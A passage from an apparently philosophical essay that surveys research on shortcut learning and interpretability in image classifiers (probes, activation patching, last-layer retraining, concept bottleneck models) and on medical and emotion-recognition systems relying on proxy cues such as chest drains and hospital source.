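Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A probe pointed to sex, body mass index and several other things, whereas ICON pointed mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on people among whom sex was unrelated to drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of the network's advantage over guessing had come from sex.

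For a network that estimates age from brain scans, the probe's highest score after age was for employment status. Presumably, older people are more likely to have retired, so activity that tracks age also predicts employment. ICON's score for employment was practically zero, and a separate statistical test found no sign that the network's estimates depended on employment after accounting for age and other factors. The researchers still recommend following up ICON's results with such tests, because ICON involves observing the network without changing it.

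*Hide and Seek* (2026) describes another auditing method and tests it on shortcuts of known strength. The more classifiers relied on an inserted shortcut, the less importance the method assigned to real features of the pictures. This importance correlated with how well the classifiers performed without the shortcut, at 0.85 on one collection of pictures and 0.82 on another.

### Information that nothing uses

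A probe that avoids all these mistakes still shows only that information is present. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared the information present in a network with the information it uses. They trained a vision transformer to count black shapes, which it did perfectly. A vision transformer divides a picture into small squares and keeps a list of numbers for each square, plus one for the whole picture.

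The test for reliance was *activation patching*, which means running the network on two pictures, copying part of its activity from one run into the other, and seeing whether the answer changes. In the last layers, a probe on a single square containing a shape identified the total number of shapes more than 90% of the time, but copying that square's activity had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes on the same squares did much worse, yet copying the activity could change the answer from 1 to 2. A researcher using only the probe would have wrongly located the counting in the last layers.

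*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) provides an even starker example. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, received questions about navigation and questions about logic. At one layer, a probe using the full activity told the two kinds apart perfectly, and even a randomly chosen direction was 82.5% accurate on average. The direction with by far the strongest effect on the model's behaviour was only 54% accurate.

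*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that many probes can reach the same accuracy by using different directions in a network's activity, so high accuracy doesn't show which direction, if any, the network uses. To find out, researchers have to change the activity along a direction and see what happens to the output.

Networks can also represent a shortcut cue without relying on it. In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) identified the visual patterns behind a shortcut in a network that had learned it, then found the same patterns, still distinct, in a network trained without the shortcut. The patterns became useful for predicting the label again once the researchers restored the correlation in the pictures. So finding that a cow classifier represents grass wouldn't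 show that it uses grass to identify cows, just as a farmer's noticing the grass wouldn't show that the farmer identifies cows by it.

### Retraining only the last step

An image classifier usually has many layers that turn a picture into a list of features, and a last layer that scores each label by a weighted sum of those features. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, a network might label a gull in a forest "landbird". It might have failed to represent the gull, or it might have represented the gull well but given the forest too much weight.

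Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) distinguished these possibilities by testing the same networks on images of birds against plain grey backgrounds (*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*).

| Training pictures with bird and background matching | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
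| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row was trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, and it did badly when tested on them. When the background was removed, it recognised birds about as well as the other networks.

The researchers also found that a network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose positive scores mean "waterbird", and that a gull contributes 2 and a forest −3. The total is −1, so the network labels the gull a landbird. Against a plain grey background, which contributes nothing, the same gull scores 2 and the network correctly labels it a waterbird.

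If the weights are the problem, changing them should be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues took a network trained on the standard pictures, kept every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a reliable cue in most of those pictures.

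The new last layer is in effect a linear probe for waterbirds. In the balanced pictures, the background no longer predicts the label, so the probe is protected from the fault that Kumar and colleagues described, at least with respect to the background.

These networks had a head start because they had already trained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. But small networks without this pretraining gave similar results. They were trained on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a coat or a dress in the bottom half. Each digit always appeared with the same garment in training, and the networks learned to rely entirely on the digit, scoring 0% on the worst group when the pairing was broken. A new last layer could still separate coats from dresses with high accuracy. With cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart, this worked well only if some of the training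 pictures had broken the pairing.

Later studies found limits to the remedy. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried it on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the network susceptible to spurious correlations. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how much the background still shifted a network's scores on Waterbirds, where 0 means no effect. Retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 89.8% but reduced the background's influence only from 0.89 to 0.61, so the background still affected the scores behind many correct labels.

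### Does a network have a concept it carries but doesn't use?

One might say that a network with good bird features had the concept WATERBIRD all along but failed to apply it. Quilty-Dunn's view seems to allow this, since he thinks a thinker can store a concept in memory without being able to retrieve it.

But the trainee who says "cow" at the sight of grass also carries the relevant information. He has good eyesight, so his brain registers the horns, the udder and the hump. A probe in his visual system could presumably separate cows from camels almost perfectly, and if his employer told him to go by the animal rather than the ground, he could sort correctly within minutes. He has what he needs to learn the concept COW, but this doesn't give him the concept before that instruction. Quilty-Dunn could agree, because he requires a stored symbol for cows, and decodable information about their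 shape need not amount to one.

The network's features may likewise respond to webbed feet and long bills without anything inside it grouping gulls with pelicans and mallards. In that case, the network lacked the category until the new last layer learned it from the balanced labels, using those features.

The original network did use its bird features on the grey pictures, with its original last layer and no retraining. On the other pictures, the background outweighed them. A birdwatcher who trusted habitat too much would make the same kind of mistake, and we would say she was bad at weighing evidence, not that she lacked the concept. By contrast, the count can be decoded from the final squares in Huang and Chang's counting network, but changing those squares doesn't affect the answer.

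So for information to count as evidence that a system has a concept, the system should at least be able to use it without an engineer's help. The waterbird network can do this for one task, which makes it somewhat better placed than the trainee, who wouldn't look at the animal even if the background were grey. But the network can use the information only to choose between two labels, so it would still fail the tests that Evans and Camp set.

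### Models that have to go through named concepts

Instead of searching a network for concepts afterwards, engineers can build them in. A *concept bottleneck model* has two parts. The first, *g*, takes a picture *x* and gives a score to each item on a fixed list, such as "black bill" or "yellow belly". The second, *f*, sees only those scores and chooses the label:

label = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

If the model calls a crow a gull, an engineer can find the wrong score and correct it. This is useful only if the score called "black bill" depends on the bill. The first part of the model learns from labelled pictures like any other classifier, and the labels indicate that a picture contains a black bill but not where it is.

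In 2023, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, showed what can go wrong when two items on the list tend to occur together. They generated pictures of solid shapes, including a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles), and varied how often each pair of shapes appeared together. Then they tested the models on pictures in which the shapes were unrelated. These are some of their results for pairs that *always* appeared together in training:

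| Pair | Accuracy for the first | Accuracy for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cone and cube | 99.8% | 45.1% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% |

In the first two rows, the model had learned one shape and used it as a proxy cue for the other. It got the torus right almost every time but did worse than chance on the icosphere. In the last row, it had learned neither shape properly. With a perfect correlation, the model could not have worked out from the training pictures which shape each label meant.

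Accuracy for the icosphere dropped even when the correlation was imperfect, starting at about 0.9, or at a lower correlation with less training data. The problem didn't show up on a test set with the same correlation as the training set. Giving more weight in training to pictures with only one of the two shapes helped, raising accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6% at a correlation of 0.94.

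Heidemann and colleagues found similar faults using real photographs. They edited the bill out of one bird photograph, and the model still gave high scores to statements about the bill's colour, length and shape. When they removed the whole head, two of the three scores stayed high. The digits 1 and 2 often occur together on German traffic signs. Erasing the 1 hardly changed the score for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both.

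Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested more systematically whether such models' scores depend on the right part of the picture. They covered either the part of a bird that a score was supposed to describe or an unrelated part. Covering the right part changed the score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. With a bird's tail covered, for example, the model still gave the tail's colour, apparently using the body or head. For photographs of everyday objects, the average changes were 0.144 and 0.095 respectively.

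People also infer the colour of parts they can't see. If a branch hides a crow's tail, anyone who knows crows will say that the tail is black. So answering without seeing the tail doesn't show that a model lacks the concept of a tail. A more revealing test would be to paint the tail white and leave the rest of the crow unchanged. A person would then say that the tail is white, and a model that still answered "black" would be treating the body as better evidence about the tail than the tail itself.

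But correlations can't be the whole explanation. Raman and colleagues also made pictures in which the shape in each position was unrelated to the others, so there was no shortcut to learn. The models got every answer right on these pictures. Yet by making adversarial changes elsewhere in the picture, the researchers could shift the score for a shape, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at least 0.4 on average and by more than 0.9 in the deepest models. Because these changes were chosen to mislead the models, they show how far irrelevant parts of a picture could shift the score, not how often this would happen.

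More varied training pictures reduced some of these problems. Newer designs gave mixed results. On the bird photographs, one design's scores changed by only 0.007 when the researchers covered an unrelated part of the bird and by 0.008 when they covered the relevant part, so the scores hardly depended even on the part that should have mattered.

### What intervening adds, and what it leaves open

A score named after a category can depend on something other than that category, so researchers also change the activity inside a network and observe the effect on its output. This is better evidence than a probe of what the network relies on, because changing information that merely accompanies the cause of an output won't change the output.

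Wang and Lu used this approach to follow the background of a Waterbirds picture through a network. They ran the network on a bird with its background and again with the background replaced. Then, at one layer at a time, they took the activity at the background's location from the second run and put it into the first. They measured how much of the background's effect this undid:

*W* = (original score − score after the swap) / (original score − score with the background replaced).

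Suppose a duck on a lake scores 6 for "waterbird", and the same duck without the lake scores 2. If swapping the activity at some layer lowers the score to 3, then *W* = (6 − 3)/(6 − 2) = 0.75, which means the swap removes three quarters of the lake's effect.

In most cases *W* was high in the early layers, then fell and stayed low, typically from about 60% of the way through the network. The lake still affected the answer after that point, but replacing the activity at the lake's location no longer removed the effect. The influence must have spread to other places, such as the activity at the duck's location. An engineer therefore can't assume that, late in the network, activity at the duck's location is only about the duck.

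Wang and Lu used these measurements to choose a layer for each picture. At that layer, the background's influence had begun to spread, but replacing the activity at the background's location would still undo much of it. Making this replacement gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.8% and reduced the background's influence to 0.14, compared with 0.61 after retraining the last layer. However, the method requires someone to specify where the cue is in the picture.

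*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses the harder version of Waterbirds, in which every training bird is on its matching background. The labels therefore don't specify which feature the network should rely on, and the paper tests whether the network's internal representations can be used to specify it. This requires the representation chosen for "bird" to be about birds, and intervening on that representation isn't enough to establish that it is.

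Huang and Chang point out that patching, which copies activity from one input into another, can show which parts of a network influence its answer without showing whether those parts carry reliable information about the task or some intermediate signal. In their counting network, copying the activity for one shape from a picture with two shapes into a picture with one changed the answer from 1 to 2, although the same shape was already there. The activity wasn't simply a record of the total, because copying a shape's activity from a picture with three shapes into a picture with one raised the answer only to 2.

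The grass classifier poses the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose an engineer finds a unit in it that is active for 95% of the cows and only 5% of the camels. When she forces the unit on, the network outputs "cow" for any picture, and when she forces it off, the network outputs "camel". A unit that detected grass would behave in exactly this way, because this network outputs "cow" in response to grass. The unit may therefore be a grass detector, even though she could reasonably name it the cow unit.

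To find out which it is, she has to go back to the photographs and see whether the unit responds to a cow on sand. Even if she identifies exactly what activates the unit, she won't know what the output "cow" means if Cappelen and Dever are right that its meaning depends on the network's training as well as its workings.

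## Classifiers built for real use

Researchers chose the misleading background in Waterbirds deliberately. In hospital data, the cue is there without anyone having chosen it, and it may go unnoticed until a classifier is used on patients from somewhere else or a radiologist reviews its mistakes. The best-known cases, from 2018 to 2020, involve research models tested on outside data, not products that doctors relied on, and the networks are now old.

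### Pneumonia and the hospital it came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both sources reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

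The network did no worse on the Indiana X-rays than on those from Mount Sinai alone, where it scored 0.805, or the NIH alone, where it scored 0.733. It scored 0.931 only when tested on the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays together. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH's, so a network could do well on the combined test just by detecting where an X-ray came from. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients by hospital scored 0.861.

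Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token wouldn't have done much to hide the source, because most regions of a typical NIH image were each enough to identify it. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish emergency X-rays from ward X-rays every time. The researchers learned why only by inspecting the images by hand. The two departments had machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had black and white reversed.

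So the source could be decoded. To test whether a classifier would rely on it, the researchers built five training sets in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia but the rates at the two sources varied.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
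| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. Still, when the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals where it was trained. Unequal rates raised its score at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana.

### COVID-19 from two piles of X-rays

In 2020 several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive examples from one source and negative examples from another, so any difference between the sources separated the two classes perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

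To find the cues, they made maps of which parts of an X-ray most affected the output. The maps often highlighted the left and right markers and the edges of the image. They then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This multiplied the odds of COVID-19 that the network gave the negative X-ray by about a million, and divided the odds it gave the positive one by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

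Testing a network at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a network that relies on sex will keep some of its accuracy after the move. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

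Better data can remove particular cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

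### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined a network trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist who reviewed the network's misses noticed that many were collapsed lungs without a drain. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

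About 80% of the positive test cases had a drain. Out of 100 patients with a collapsed lung, a network that detected only drains would find the 80 whom doctors had already treated and miss the 20 who might die without treatment.

However, mislabelling alone could produce a gap about as large as the one between 0.94 and 0.77, so the gap is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it looks. Oakden-Rayner's *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) checked the labels in the same collection. The label "pneumothorax" was right for about 90% of the positive cases overall, but for only 60% of those without drains. If 40% of the undrained "positives" had no pneumothorax, even a perfect classifier could rank those only at chance, and its AUC would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With 90% of labels correct, it would be 0.95.

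*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides better evidence. Networks gave higher scores for pneumothorax when the image showed a chest drain, whether or not the patient had the disease. Drains also explained much of the difference in the networks' accuracy between male and female patients, which was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains.

The drain may sometimes have been the only cue a network could learn from. In many of the X-rays with drains, the lung no longer looked collapsed, presumably because the treatment had worked. A network that answered "pneumothorax" for such an X-ray matched the label, but the label described the patient's history more than anything still visible in the lung.

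### Do newer research models still use the drain?

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) compared an older type of network with two medical foundation models, which are large networks already trained on many medical images. They built a training set in which 75% of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others didn't. The table gives AUCs on X-rays where drain and disease go together and those where they conflict.

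| Model | Together | In conflict | Together, adjusted | In conflict, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

The older network did far worse than chance on the conflict cases. The foundation models did better but still relied on the drain. The researchers then rescaled the scores separately for X-rays with and without drains, as if the disease were equally common in both groups. All three models improved on the conflict cases, so they must have carried some information about the disease that the drain had outweighed. The background outweighed the bird in the same way in Waterbirds. However, this adjustment requires someone to tell the system whether each new patient has a drain.

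Since Kina and Petersen put the shortcut into the training data on purpose, their results don't show how often it arises in ordinary data. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six published models as they were, and five did better on X-rays with drains. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, trained new classifiers on top of one of those models, MedCLIP, and found only a small gap (AUC 0.840 with drains, 0.812 without). But a program had labelled the drains in patients without the disease, and three of the five images the researchers looked at were labelled "no drain" but had one. Such errors could hide a larger gap.

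*RoentMod* (2025) describes a program that adds a single disease to a healthy X-ray. Every diagnostic model tested on the edited images also changed its predictions for other diseases. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the predicted probability of a hernia. The problem seems to persist in research models, though its size varies a good deal.

### Systems in clinical use

There is less evidence about products that hospitals use. The University of Tokyo Hospital has used CXR-AID, a Fujifilm program, since April 2023. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, checked its results against CT scans, which directly show the air around a collapsed lung. The program detected 61% of the collapsed lungs, including 97% of the large ones, and gave a false alarm for about 6% of the lungs without the condition.

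The program found 34 of the 50 collapsed lungs with a chest tube (68%) and 42 of the 64 without one (66%), so there is no sign that it depended on the tube. But a tube removes air, so the collapses with tubes may have been smaller and harder to see, in which case the tube might still have helped. The false alarms suggest that the program responds to something like the edge of a lung, since ten of the 19 came from folds of skin and only two from medical devices.

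Epic's sepsis model is a less reassuring case. It uses electronic records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that more than half of US hospitals use it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, its accuracy was 62% on data from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53%, little better than guessing, on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suspects that some of the records encode doctors' own suspicion of sepsis. If so, the blood culture is a proxy cue like the chest drain, and the model does best once a doctor has noticed the problem. Epic replied that studies in other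 clinical settings had found benefits for patients.

Breast screening shows a milder difficulty. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's system found 54.1% of cancers in past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. When researchers ran it at 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, the data had shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold for flagging a case. Another study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, reports that setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. These results show that the same score can mean different things on different machines, but not that the systems use a shortcut.

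### Scowls and anger

A CT scan can settle whether the classifier was right about a collapsed lung, but there is no equivalent test for emotions. An emotion recognition system labels a person "angry" or "happy" from facial movements, and researchers can check the label only against what the person reports or what has just happened to them. The facial movements are at best a symptom of the emotion, as behaviour is of pain in Fodor's example.

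People hide their anger from their employers, and they scowl when they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, concluded that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary greatly between cultures, situations and individuals. Barrett estimates that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry.

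Suppose an employee is angry in 50 of 1,000 moments, and scowls in 30% of the angry moments and 4% of the other 950. That makes 15 angry scowls and 38 others. A system that detected scowls perfectly and labelled each one as anger would be wrong about 72% of the scowls it labelled, and it would miss 35 of the 50 angry moments.

A further problem is that the labels in many training sets record what annotators thought a face expressed. A classifier that matched every label would predict how people judge faces, which might be what an animator wants, but it wouldn't predict what the person in the picture feels.

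The link may be more regular than these figures suggest. In 2021 Alan Cowen and his colleagues used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. But they measured situations rather than feelings, and an average over millions of videos is weak evidence of what one employee feels at a given moment.

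Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it generally allows them but classes them as high-risk. The Act's preamble distinguishes the cue from the state, so detecting a smile counts as emotion recognition only if someone uses the smile to infer an emotion. It also excludes pain and fatigue, so a program that detects tiredness in pilots falls outside the definition. The preamble's reasons for concern include doubts about the science and the power that employers and schools have over people. A more accurate system would address only the first concern, and the ban applies however accurate the system is.

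### When a proxy is good enough

Many proxies work well. A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air, so burnt toast can set it off. But the householder only wants it to wake her if there might be a fire, and checking the kitchen takes little effort. She has no reason to ask whether the alarm has the concept FIRE. Someone who treats a classifier's output as evidence, without attributing any content to it, could take the same attitude to every classifier.

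Whether a proxy is good enough depends on what the user wants to do. A network that detects only drains would suit a hospital that wanted to count patients with drains. A health service deciding where to send more lung specialists would want to know that pneumonia is common at Mount Sinai. Knowing the hospital doesn't help a doctor at Mount Sinai tell which of her patients are ill, so the AUC that matters to her is 0.805, not 0.931.

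The link also has to hold for everyone the user serves. Hospitals rely on pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passed through a finger. In 2020 Michael Sjoding and his colleagues found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. A user could discover this by checking each group separately, without asking anything about concepts.

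A user has reason to care whether a classifier has the concept when she expects changes that nobody can list in advance. If she wanted only the label, and someone had measured the classifier's reliability in every condition where she would rely on it, it is hard to see what she would gain from knowing that it had the concept. In practice nobody has measured all of that, and machines, treatments and patients change. A radiologist knows that a drain is a treatment, so if her hospital began inserting drains for some other reason, she would stop taking them as a sign of a collapsed lung. A network with fixed weights that had learned to rely on drains would keep treating them as a sign.

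But having the concept doesn't guarantee good performance. In the Tokyo study, trainee doctors working without the program found only 47% of the collapsed lungs, though they surely knew what a collapsed lung was. The program alone found 61%. A patient would do better with the program than with a trainee who merely understood the condition, at least while the X-rays stayed much the same.

Using a classifier can break the link between its cue and the category. Employees who know that a camera is scoring their smiles will smile more. If Wiens is right about the sepsis model and doctors began waiting for its alarm before ordering tests, the alarm would lose the information it depended on. A test on old records can't reveal this, because the doctors in those records weren't waiting for the alarm.

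### Failures that nobody records

Hardly anyone designing an experiment would have thought to test for reversed black and white in one department's X-rays, or for doctors' suspicions in a patient's records. Researchers found these cues by observing classifiers on real data. Such observations also show who is harmed when a classifier relies on these cues, such as patients whose collapsed lungs have not yet been treated.

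But a drop in performance at a new hospital can have several causes. Mount Sinai's X-rays came mostly from inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, while Indiana's came from outpatients. Mount Sinai's labels also counted a case as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The researchers had to build their own training sets to separate the effect of unequal pneumonia rates from other causes.

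Published cases also don't show how often proxies fail, because nobody has a reason to investigate a proxy that has worked for years. Hospitals don't keep good records of failures either. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, they often monitor radiology AI through informal feedback and occasional audits. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes more systematic monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which uses 17 algorithms, mostly to outline organs or process images. Weekly counts revealed that one algorithm had stopped running because the description attached to its scans had changed. Such counts wouldn't detect a classifier that kept running and gave right answers because of the wrong cue.

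The problem gets worse if no radiologist reads the images. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals could no longer compare the program's reports with a radiologist's, and suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the program labelled normal. If they read 300 and found no missed disease, they could be about 95% confident that the program was missing disease in fewer than 1% of such X-rays. A sample like this would record successes as well as failures, though only for that hospital's current patients and machines.
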